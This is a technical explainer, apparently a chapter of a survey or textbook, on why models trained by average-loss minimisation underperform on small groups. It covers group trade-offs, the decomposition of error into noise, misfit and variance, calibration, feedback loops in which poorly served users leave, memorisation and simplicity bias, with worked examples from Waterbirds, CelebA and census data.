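Unlike an unseen domain, a small group in the training data contributes to the average loss, but only in proportion to its size. If one model has to serve several groups and cannot fit them all, minimising the average favours the large groups. A model can also do worse on a group because the group has too few examples or because its outcomes are harder to predict, and those problems have different remedies.

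### The price of an error in each group

ERM minimises $\sum_g \alpha_g \hat R_g(f)$, the sum of the groups' training losses weighted by their shares of the data. If a change to the model lowers group $h$'s loss by one unit and raises group $g$'s, the average still falls as long as group $g$'s loss rises by less than $\alpha_h/\alpha_g$. On Waterbirds, this ratio is about 62 when $h$ is the largest group (landbirds on land) and $g$ is the smallest (waterbirds on land). A change that cuts error on landbirds on land by one percentage point therefore lowers the average error even if it raises error on waterbirds on land by 62 points.

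The simplest example is a model that has to predict the same number $c$ for everyone. Suppose the true value is 0 for 90% of the examples and 1 for the other 10%. With squared loss, the average is

$$0.9\,c^2 + 0.1\,(1-c)^2$$

The derivative is $2c - 0.2$, so the minimum is at $c = 0.1$. There, the majority's loss is 0.01, the minority's is 0.81, and the average is 0.09. Choosing $c = 0.5$ instead makes the larger of the two losses as small as possible. Each group then has a loss of 0.25, so the average rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

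For any minority share, the constant that ERM selects is equal to that share:

| Minority share | Prediction | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0900 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |

Down the table, the average loss falls while the minority's loss rises. Squared loss still moves the prediction a little towards the minority, because it penalises large errors heavily. With absolute loss, the average in the 90/10 case is $0.1 + 0.8c$ for $c$ between 0 and 1, which is lowest at $c = 0$. The minority then has no influence on the prediction, and the same is true for any minority share below one half.

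The background classifier on Waterbirds is similarly all-or-nothing. It misclassifies every image in the two small groups, but this adds little to its average error because those groups contain only 240 training images. Trained networks can come close to this when regularisation stops them from fitting every example. With a very strong weight-decay penalty, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had an average training accuracy of 97.6% but only 35.7% on the worst group, waterbirds on land, where it classified 20 of 56 images correctly. The 36 errors in that group lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point. With early stopping, the network got only 4 of the 56 right.

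How much average accuracy is lost by helping the worst group depends on the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks with group DRO under the strong penalty. On CelebA, switching from ERM to group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7% and lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 93.5%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 21.3% to 84.6% and average accuracy from 95.7% to 96.6%. Both can rise because ERM minimises cross-entropy plus the penalty, not the number of errors. Doing poorly on a small group therefore doesn't always improve accuracy elsewhere.

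### More majority data cannot narrow the gap

The pattern in the table holds more generally, as Kim and colleagues prove. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the risks of the majority and the minority, and let $\rho$ be the majority's share. Suppose $f$ minimises the average risk at share $\rho$, and $f'$ minimises it at a larger share $\rho'$. Each model is at least as good as the other on its own mixture:

$$\rho R_1(f) + (1-\rho)R_2(f) \le \rho R_1(f') + (1-\rho)R_2(f')$$

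$$\rho' R_1(f') + (1-\rho')R_2(f') \le \rho' R_1(f) + (1-\rho')R_2(f)$$

Adding the two inequalities, collecting terms and dividing by $\rho' - \rho$ gives

$$R_2(f') - R_1(f') \;\ge\; R_2(f) - R_1(f)$$

So as the majority's share rises, the minority's risk minus the majority's cannot fall. The same two inequalities imply that the majority's risk cannot rise and the minority's cannot fall.

Kim and colleagues state the result for two groups, one in which a spurious feature always agrees with the label and one in which it always disagrees. If the labels are balanced, the correlation between feature and label is $2\rho - 1$, or 0.9 when the majority has a 95% share. The proof works more generally, for any two groups and any fixed set of models. It requires an exact minimiser of the risks in question, so it covers training losses, or expected losses with unlimited data, but not the test losses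 of a model trained on a small sample. The result also allows the difference to stay the same, or to be negative if the minority is easier to predict.

In a simulation, Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN, a pretrained network that classifies a new row of a table by a weighted vote of labelled example rows. Two groups each supplied 45% of the examples and two others 5% each. On test data with equally sized groups, accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% for the worst group. Examples from the same group received 97% of the voting weight for a typical row from a large group, but 23% for a typical row from a small one. TabPFN does not minimise a loss over the example rows, so the proof does not apply to it directly, but its predictions favoured the large groups in much the same way.

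### When there is no trade

As with pooled domains, the group shares make no difference if one model has the lowest possible risk in every group. In the example with one constant, adding an input that identifies the group would let the model predict 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority, and both losses would be zero.

Two conditions are needed for this. The set of models must be rich enough to contain the best predictor, and the input must reveal any difference between the groups that matters for the prediction. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe two situations that satisfy the second condition. In one, the group adds no information about the label once the input is known. In the other, the input itself identifies the group. With $A$ for the group, the best prediction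 from the input alone is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X] = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X, A=a]\;P(A=a\mid X)$$

If $X$ determines the group, only one term on the right remains, and the best prediction for the whole population is also the best for that group.

Waterbirds meets the second condition, because every image shows the bird and the bird determines the label. A perfect bird recogniser would make no errors in any group. The trade-off between groups on Waterbirds therefore comes from limits on the network and its training, not from the task.

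The second version of the product-review example in the previous section fails this condition because the text does not show which group wrote it, so a larger model would not remove the conflict between the groups. With equal numbers of reviews, the pooled model's error rate was 10% in group A and 45% in group B. If group B wrote more than four sevenths of the reviews, the best prediction after "It does the job" would flip, and the error rates would become 50% in group A and 15% in group B.

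In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) say that two groups have a feature conflict when their best classifiers differ. They calculate its effect on error rates for normally distributed features, where a spurious feature indicates the correct label in one group and the wrong one in the other. When the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core feature, a classifier built for one group can have an error rate of 1.3% in that group, but any single classifier used for both has an error rate of at least 15.9% in one of them.

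Contrary to their general theorem, a conflict does not always raise the worst-group risk. Suppose the best classifier for the harder group is wrong 30% of the time on that group and 20% of the time on the easier one. No classifier can then bring the worst-group risk below 30%, even if another would do better on the easier group. The 1.3% is also hard to achieve in practice, because it requires knowing whether the spurious feature is misleading for each new image.

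### Misfit, too few examples and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected loss into three parts. For a given input, let $y^*$ be the best possible prediction, $\hat y$ the prediction of a model trained on one random training set, and $\bar y$ the average of $\hat y$ over many training sets of the same size. With squared loss, the expected loss in group $g$ is

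$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g[(Y-y^*)^2]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g[(y^*-\bar y)^2]}_{\text{misfit}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g[(\bar y-\hat y)^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Statisticians call the middle term bias, in a sense unrelated to prejudice. The 0-1 loss has a similar decomposition, but variance can lower this loss, because random variation sometimes corrects an answer that is usually wrong.

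The trade between groups appears in the misfit. In the 90/10 example with unlimited data, the minority's entire loss of 0.81 is misfit. More data of the same kind would not reduce it, but a more flexible model might. Stronger regularisation tends to increase it.

Variance is the error that comes from having too few training examples. Under standard theory, it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group. Sagawa and colleagues use $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ as a rule of thumb for the gap between training and test loss. For Waterbirds, this predicts a gap about eight times as large in the smallest group as in the largest. In their strongly regularised group DRO network, the accuracy gaps were 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest, an even larger ratio. Chen and colleagues estimate the exponent from the data, separately for each group,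 rather than fixing it at one half.

Examples from other groups can help too. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's risk with one term for its own examples and one for the total number $n$:

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Under this model, if the constants are the same for every group, the minority makes up a larger share of the training set that minimises the average risk than it does of the population. With $p = 1/2$ and a minority that makes up 10% of the population, the best share is about 19%. An extra example helps a small group more than a large one, and up to that share this outweighs the minority's smaller weight in the average. The formula doesn't describe every case, because it implies that each group's risk approaches $\delta_g$ as the data grow, whatever the group's share. In the example with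 one constant, the losses depend on the shares however much data there is.

**Noise** is the loss that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available inputs. Chen and colleagues show that if one group has more noise than another, the only ways to equalise their losses are to gather more informative inputs or to accept a predictor with more misfit or variance than the best one.

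Chen and colleagues show in case studies how the causes combine. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on part of a set of 32,561 census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 38.8% of the high-earning men and 44.8% of the high-earning women. The gap between these rates shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, so part of it was due to variance. Their fitted curves suggest that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. The model also wrongly classed 11.1% of the lower-earning men and 3.3% of the lower-earning women as high earners. The curves suggest that this gap of about 8 points would remain in full, so more records of the same kind would not narrow it.

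Better data might narrow the gap between groups. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the data predict pay better for male managers than for female managers, and that finer job categories could reduce the difference. In a separate study of book ratings, the mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves suggested that sampling more reviews from the less represented gender could close this gap completely.

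A model does not always perform worse on a small group. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, loss was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data. Accuracy was not highest for White patients, who made up 70.8%. Error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, although their death rates were similar (10.9% and 10.3%).

Misfit is hard to separate from noise in practice. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers often cannot estimate either term directly because the best possible classifier is usually unavailable. Chen and colleagues' estimates of the noise in the income data vary widely by method. For men, one method gives 10% to 19% and another gives at most 4%. The estimates were consistently higher for men than for women, so the ranking is more credible than the amounts.

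### Why an ideal predictor can score differently across groups

Noise can differ between groups even when the same rule links inputs to labels in both. Suppose a blood test gives either a high or a borderline result. In both groups, 95% of patients with a high result have an infection, as do 40% of those with a borderline result. The best prediction is "infected" after a high result, which is wrong 5% of the time, and "not infected" after a borderline one, which is wrong 40% of the time. If 80% of results are high in group A but only 50% in group B, the error rate is 12% in group A and 22.5% in group B. No other way of using this test would make fewer errors in group B.

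Pfohl and colleagues analyse several ways in which groups can differ, including their inputs, how common the outcome is, and the rule that connects inputs to outcome. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of these cases, even with unlimited and representative data. They recommend also comparing performance after weighting the data so that the inputs have the same distribution in each population. This removes the difference in the blood-test example, because patients with the same result have the same error rate in both groups.

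They tried this on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. In predicting income, the inputs explained much of the difference in performance, and adding race and ethnicity to them improved predictions only slightly. In predicting enrolment in public health insurance, differences generally remained after weighting, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the relationship between inputs and enrolment differs between groups.

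The weighted comparison can also hide a bad model. If the rule is the same in every group, any model that does not use group membership will perform equally well or badly across groups on patients with the same inputs. A model that fails on inputs common only in group B would therefore pass the comparison. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that the labels are accurate and that good prediction for each group serves the goal of fairness, which is not true of every application.

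### Calibration by group does not equalise error rates

Under some conditions, ERM produces scores that are calibrated by group. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. It is calibrated by group if this also holds within each group.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, relate calibration to how close a model's risk $R(f)$ is to $R^*$, the risk of an ideal score that uses both the input and the group. A group's calibration gap is the average distance between a member's score and the actual frequency of the outcome among members with that score. For a group with share $\alpha_g$, they prove that

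$$\text{calibration gap in group } g \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{R(f)-R^*}{\kappa\,\alpha_g}}$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the loss. For squared loss, $\kappa = 1$ and the excess risk $R(f) - R^*$ is the mean squared distance between the model's score and the ideal one. The ideal score is exactly calibrated by group, so a score close to it is nearly calibrated. A small group contributes little to the mean squared distance, so its scores can be further from the ideal. With an excess risk of 0.001, the bound is 0.09 for a group with half of the data and 0.28 for a group with 5%. In the worst case, the gap is at least of order $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ for any training method.

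ERM produces a model that is nearly calibrated within each group if the set of models is rich enough, there are enough examples, and the input approximately reveals the group. The example in which the model predicts a single constant doesn't meet the first and third conditions. Its prediction of 0.1 is calibrated overall because 10% of all examples have the value 1, but it doesn't match the true frequencies of that value in the two groups, which are 0 and 1.

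Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt tested the theory with logistic regression on a larger version of the census income data, with 48,842 people. The scores were nearly calibrated by gender and race, even when the model did not receive the group as an input. The differences in calibration shrank as the number of training examples grew, but the differences in scores between groups among people with the same outcome did not shrink.

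Calibrated scores can still lead to unequal error rates when the outcome is more common in one group. Suppose a score is either 0.2 or 0.8 and is calibrated in both groups, and the model predicts the outcome whenever the score is 0.8:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 50% | 20% |
| People who have the outcome | 50% | 32% |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Missed among those with the outcome | 20% | 50% |
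| False alarms among those without it | 20% | 6% |

Both groups have the same accuracy, but people in group B who have the outcome are two and a half times as likely to be missed as those in the other group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove a lower bound on this kind of inequality for an ideal score. The bound is the share of the outcome's variance that the inputs and the group leave unexplained, multiplied by the average gap between a group's outcome rate and the overall rate. The inequality therefore persists even with unlimited data, unless prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in every group.

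This conflict was central to a dispute about a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States. Journalists at ProPublica reported that the score had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and the company behind it replied that the score was calibrated by race. Both claims can be true. Calibration by itself is a weak guarantee, because a score that gives everyone their group's average risk is perfectly calibrated by group but cannot distinguish members of the same group.

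### When poorly served users leave

So far the group shares have been fixed. They can change if a developer keeps retraining a model on data from its own users, because people who get poor results may stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the expected number of users $\lambda_g$ in group $g$ from one round to the next as

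$$\lambda_g^{(t+1)} = \lambda_g^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_g(f_t)\big) + b_g$$

Here $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and $b_g$ is the number of new users. The developer then uses ERM to fit the next model to the new mix of users.

One of their examples again uses a single prediction for everyone, with true values of −1 in one group and 1 in the other. If the groups are equally large, ERM predicts 0, and each group has a squared loss of 1. Suppose that in each round a fraction $e^{-R}$ of users with loss $R$ stay, and both groups gain the same number of new users. If the first group becomes slightly larger by chance, the prediction moves towards −1, and a larger fraction of that group stays. While the groups are nearly equal in size, each round multiplies the difference between them by $3/e$, about 1.10. The prediction eventually approaches −1, and the other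 group's loss approaches 4.

The average loss falls from 1 towards 0 because nearly all the remaining users belong to the well-served group. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) makes the more general point that repeated training can improve overall accuracy while a shrinking minority gets worse results. A developer who tracks only the average might miss this decline.

If only a fraction $e^{-2R}$ stayed, the multiplier would be $5/e^2$, or about 0.68, and the gap would shrink until the groups were balanced again, because the equal numbers of new users would outweigh the few who stayed. With absolute loss, however, the prediction jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the numbers differ, and Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can keep the groups in balance. If one model could fit both groups perfectly, there would be no trade-off between them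 to amplify.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task with two groups of equal size. One linear classifier worked well for both, but the best classifier for either group alone was only 50% accurate on the other. Each group gained 1,000 new users per round, and users left in proportion to the error rate. ERM started with similar, high accuracy on both groups, but in most runs its accuracy on one group was falling rapidly after about 300 rounds.

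Hashimoto and colleagues came closest to studying real users in a test of text autocompletion. They trained language models on 366,361 tweets, of which between 10% and 90% were in African-American English and the rest in standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets in one of the two dialects with a model's help, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate how the number of users would change. Under ERM, the simulated minority's median satisfaction was 3.7 out of 5 and its retention rate was 0.70. Under a method that gives more weight to high-loss examples, these rose to 4.0 and 0.85, while the majority's fell slightly.

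This supports the assumption that the training method affects whether people want to stay, but not the full feedback loop. The researchers assigned the dialects to the workers, so the workers were not necessarily members of the groups they represented. Nobody left the service, and no model was retrained on the users who remained.

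## Why small groups fail even when every training example is fitted

Overparameterised networks can avoid the trade-off between groups in training by bringing the loss close to zero in all of them. On new examples, they still do much worse on small groups.

Sagawa and colleagues measured this in 2019 by fine-tuning networks with ERM until they converged, keeping each network's default regularisation. They used a ResNet50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the pretrained language network BERT for MultiNLI. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

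| Dataset | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100.0 | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| CelebA | 99.9 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | 99.9 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

The networks fitted the training examples in every group, so the gaps come entirely from differences in how well they generalise to new examples from each group. Group DRO did no better on CelebA under the same settings, because a network with no training loss in any group already minimises group DRO's objective, the worst group's training loss.

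Having few examples explains only part of the gap for small groups. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues discarded most of the CelebA training images, so that each group was as small as the group of blond men. A large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group test error of only 15.1%. The number of blond men had not changed, so the extra images of other people must have contributed to the gap.

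### How a network memorises the exceptions

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, trace the failure to the order in which a network learns. The key is that an example affects the weights less and less as the network gets better at it. With labels of $-1$ and $1$ and a score $s$, cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, and the size of its gradient with respect to the score is

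$$\frac{1}{1+e^{ys}}$$

An example's influence on training is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. An example that the model gets right with 99% confidence therefore has one fiftieth of the influence of an example on which the model is undecided.

On Waterbirds, training would go roughly as follows:

1. At first all images have gradients of similar size. In 95% of them the background agrees with the label, so the network quickly learns to use the background.
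2. The loss on these images falls towards zero, and so do their gradients. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 240 exceptions, the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water.
3. The network can reduce this loss by relying more on the bird. It can also do so by using details that occur in only one image, such as the position of a particular branch.
4. If the details are enough to fit the exceptions, the loss is close to zero everywhere and training stops changing the network. A new photograph of a waterbird in a forest doesn't contain the memorised details, so the background decides the answer.

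Bayat and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial task. Each input had a core feature, a spurious feature and a set of random values unique to that example. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples, and they made it five times as large so that the model would learn it sooner. Without the random values, the model used the spurious feature at first but switched to the core feature to fit the exceptions, and it did well on the exceptions in the test set. With the random values, it reached zero training loss by memorising the exceptions and failed on new ones.

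They also prove a version of this for linear models with very little weight decay, as the number of examples grows. The model classifies new examples by the core feature alone when there are no random values, and by the spurious feature alone when there are enough random values and the spurious feature is large enough. In both cases it classifies every training example correctly, so training accuracy does not show which feature it uses on new examples.

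*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar order from a simplified model of a neural network. It tracks each example's margin, or how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary. The growth of majority examples' margins slows from the start, while the growth of a minority example's margin can speed up if the spurious feature contributes more to its learning than the core feature does.

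There is also some evidence of memorisation in real networks. One measure of it is self-influence, which is how much the probability of an example's correct label falls when that example is left out of training. Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence for the Waterbirds images and found higher values in the two small groups. The higher values are consistent with memorisation, but one would expect them in any small group, since each image makes up more of what the network can learn about the group.

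*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of a network that memorise training examples. The researchers zeroed out up to three channels in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and measured the change in training accuracy. The largest change was 11.96 points in the small groups and 2.15 points in the large ones. Test accuracy on the small groups stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if the channels held information about particular training images.

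However, this network had not fitted the small groups. Its training accuracy was 47.8% on landbirds on water and 69.6% on waterbirds on land, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks that fit every training example. The 11.96-point change also corresponds to only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a related result on CelebA, where removing fewer neurons was enough to change the network's predictions for minority examples.

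Memorisation is not always harmful. For instance, a network can memorise a mislabelled image through details that occur nowhere else and still classify similar images correctly. Preventing ERM from fitting the small groups does not solve the problem. On Waterbirds, the strong weight-decay penalty and early stopping each left worst-group test accuracy far below the fully trained network's 60.0%. That network must have learned something about the exceptions that carries over to new images, because a classifier that used only the background would score zero on the worst group.

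### Why the smallest weights favour the spurious feature

The order of learning is only part of the explanation. Many different settings of the weights fit all the training examples, and the training method determines which one the model ends up with. For a linear classifier with logistic loss and no regularisation, gradient descent approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least one:

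$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Sagawa and colleagues used this fact in 2020 to explain why a model would memorise the minority. Each of their inputs has one core feature, one spurious feature and a long vector of random noise. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. A linear model therefore memorises an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the weights, which changes the score of that example and hardly any other. Every memorised example makes the weights larger.

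Suppose there are 3,000 examples and the spurious feature equals the label in 90% of them and its opposite in the rest. The core feature is the label plus random noise with variance 1, and each noise vector has length 1. A model can then fit the data in two ways:

- **With the spurious feature.** A weight of 1 gives each of the 2,700 majority examples the required margin. The 300 exceptions start with a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 from its noise vector, which adds $2^2 = 4$ to the squared norm. The total is $1 + 300 \times 4 = 1{,}201$.
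- **With the core feature.** This feature is noisy in every group, so many of the 3,000 examples fall short of the required margin and need some help from their noise vectors. With the best choice of weight, about 0.7, the total is about 1,390.

The spurious feature gives the smaller weights, so minimising the weights favours it. If the majority's share were 80%, there would be 600 exceptions, the spurious feature's total would be 2,401, and the core feature would give the smaller weights. The true minimum uses a mixture of the two features, but the comparison shows that the result depends on how many exceptions there are and how noisy the core feature is.

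The squared norm needed to fit every training example generally grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it uses the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, with enough noise features, the worst-group error can be at least two thirds. Without noise features, which allow a model to memorise examples, a model trained with equal weight on each group can have a worst-group error below one quarter on similar data.

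The proof requires a majority share of at least 99.95%, far above the 95% in Waterbirds. It also assumes that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues point out that real core features may be accurate but hard to learn because they are more complex.

### Model size

A larger model can memorise more, so it might do worse on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority. Each input had 100 core features with noise variance 100 and 100 spurious features with noise variance 1. A classifier that averaged the core features could achieve an error rate of about 16% in every group.

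They fitted logistic regressions to random non-linear combinations of these features and varied the number of combinations. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training examples. Very large models had a lower average error, but their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%.

Changing the data could reverse this pattern. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious features with uninformative noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also did better than all the small models when the majority and minority groups were the same size. Small models had an advantage only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core features.

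In the same study, Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images. On CelebA, they trained ResNet10 networks of increasing width. On Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regressions to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of fixed features from a pretrained ResNet18. The table shows the worst-group test errors.

| Data | Reweighted training, best small model | Reweighted training, large models | Plain ERM |
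|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% at every size |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% at every size |

The well-known result that larger models do worse on small groups comes from the two middle columns. Those experiments reweighted the examples so that every group had the same total weight in the training loss. Other papers sometimes leave this out. For example, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes the image results as ERM results. Under plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size, while larger models had lower average error.

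Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ERM in more detail. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network and of BERT, started from pretrained or random weights, and trained until the networks had fitted the data. Larger models never had a clearly higher worst-group error:

- On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pretrained models did better. Going from a ResNet18 to a ResNet152 lowered the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%.
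- On two CelebA tasks, the size of pretrained models made little difference.
- For models trained from random weights, size made little difference on any dataset.

The difference in training objectives can largely reconcile these findings. A small reweighted model cannot fit every example, and its errors on the small groups are weighted heavily, so it has to use features that work in every group. Once a reweighted model is large enough to fit every example, the weights stop mattering. This holds exactly in the linear case, because the group weights do not appear in the minimum-norm problem above, so reweighted training and ERM end at the same classifier. The rising curves thus show large models losing the benefit of reweighting, which ERM never had.

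LaBonte and colleagues found something similar in long training runs. They balanced the classes by giving the rarer one more weight or sampling it more often, and fine-tuned pretrained networks to nearly zero training loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell sharply during training, to a level no better than without balancing. They suspect that the networks overfit the small group within the rarer class, because training uses its examples so often. They also found that larger pretrained models usually had better worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable balancing method.

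Pretraining is probably another reason for the gains that Pham and colleagues found, since size helped only pretrained networks. The larger pretrained networks may have done better because they started with better features for recognising birds, rather than because of the extra capacity itself.

Even under ERM, a larger model can increase a minority group's error, and the effect depends partly on how the groups are related. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed two groups with the same distribution of inputs but different rules for the outcome. For regression on random non-linear features with ERM, making an overparameterised model larger reduced the minority's error or left it unchanged. In ordinary linear regression, however, overparameterisation could increase the minority's error when the data had little noise.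 In their classification experiments, a larger model helped the minority if the two groups' rules pointed in broadly similar directions and hurt it if they pointed in opposing directions.

### Regularisation and simplicity

A preference for small weights can also lead a model to use a spurious feature when there is nothing to memorise. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study regression where the outcome depends only on core features, but spurious features are correlated with them. They measure how much a model relies on the spurious part of an input by combining that part with the core part of an unrelated input. They then compute the covariance $C$ between the model's prediction on the combined input and the outcome of the original input. If the model ignores the spurious part, $C$ is zero.

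With more examples than input dimensions and no regularisation, linear regression gives $C = 0$ on average. A penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ changes this. Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, with a correlation of $\alpha$ between them, and let the outcome equal the core feature. With unlimited data, the weight on the spurious feature is

$$w_{\text{spu}} = \frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \alpha^2}$$

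and $C = \alpha\,w_{\text{spu}}$. For $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the model gives the core feature a weight of 0.725 and the spurious feature 0.225, although the correct weights are 1 and 0. Dividing the weight between two correlated features reduces the squared norm from 1 to 0.58 and hardly changes the predictions, as long as the features stay correlated.

As the penalty grows, $C$ first rises and then falls, because a very strong penalty shrinks all predictions towards zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and some conditions on the features, the penalty that minimises test loss on the training distribution lies where $C$ is positive and still rising. Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore select a model that relies partly on the spurious feature. This reliance is sensible if the correlation persists when the model is used, and harmful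 otherwise.

Their theory also defines precisely what makes one feature simpler than another. A spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as with a plain blue background. The upper bound on $C$ increases with the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance matrix, which measures this concentration. When they processed the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks to spread the variation more evenly, the model relied less on the backgrounds.

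Large models without any penalty can behave in the same way. Bombari and Mondelli consider regression on a fixed set of random non-linear features, with many more parameters than examples. With no explicit penalty, its predictions are close to those of a linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda = \frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}\cdot\frac{2d}{n}$$

Here $2d$ is the input dimension, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how non-linear the features are. In the experiment, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 with tanh, a common non-linearity, and this was enough for the model to use the spurious feature. With an almost linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and $C$ was close to zero.

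This formula does not include the number of parameters, so once a model of this kind is very large, making it larger should change little. This fits the flat ERM results for networks trained from random weights. But the theory covers regression with fixed features, whereas a deep network also learns its features.

More data reduces the hidden penalty. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, also predict that the amount of data affects which features a network uses, but for a different reason. They treat learning as compression, where the best model has the shortest total description of the model itself and of the labels given its predictions. A more complex rule is better only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

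Suppose a simple shortcut gives the right label for 95% of examples and a complex rule for all of them. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example. If the complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it becomes worthwhile at about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about 124,000 because there are fewer errors to correct. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark changed features in the order the theory predicts. They also note that more data can be harmful if it makes a complex but unreliable cue worth learning.

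Shah and colleagues gave the standard demonstration of simplicity bias in 2020. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), they joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. One class had a 0 and a car, the other a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and larger networks, regularisation and adversarial training did not change this. However, the 2026 paper finds that the largest components of the networks' weights do respond to the photograph. A network may therefore learn a complex feature without using it much to make predictions.

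In other cases, the simple feature may interfere with learning the complex one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network on a task where the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ. Neither input is informative by itself, so the network has to combine them. If the data also contain a spurious feature that predicts the label linearly, that feature competes with the correct rule during training and eventually suppresses it.

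Simplicity may not always be the cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may learn whichever patterns occur most often in their data, and that common patterns tend to be simple. The images of digits and vehicles do not show which explanation is right. Both halves of each image predict the label equally well, but handwritten zeros look much more alike than photographs of cars do, so any particular visual pattern in the digits is more common as well as simpler.

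## What the learned features contain

A network that misclassifies a waterbird in a forest as a landbird may not have learned what waterbirds look like, or it may have learned this well enough but given the forest more weight. The second fault is much easier to repair because it can be confined to the final layer.

The last layer of most classification networks is linear. It computes a score for each class, $w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, as a weighted sum of the features $\phi(x)$ from the earlier layers (the feature extractor). A ResNet50 has 2,048 such features.

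To test what the features contain, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet50 networks with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, then evaluated them on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the grey-background images, the groups are the two kinds of bird.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
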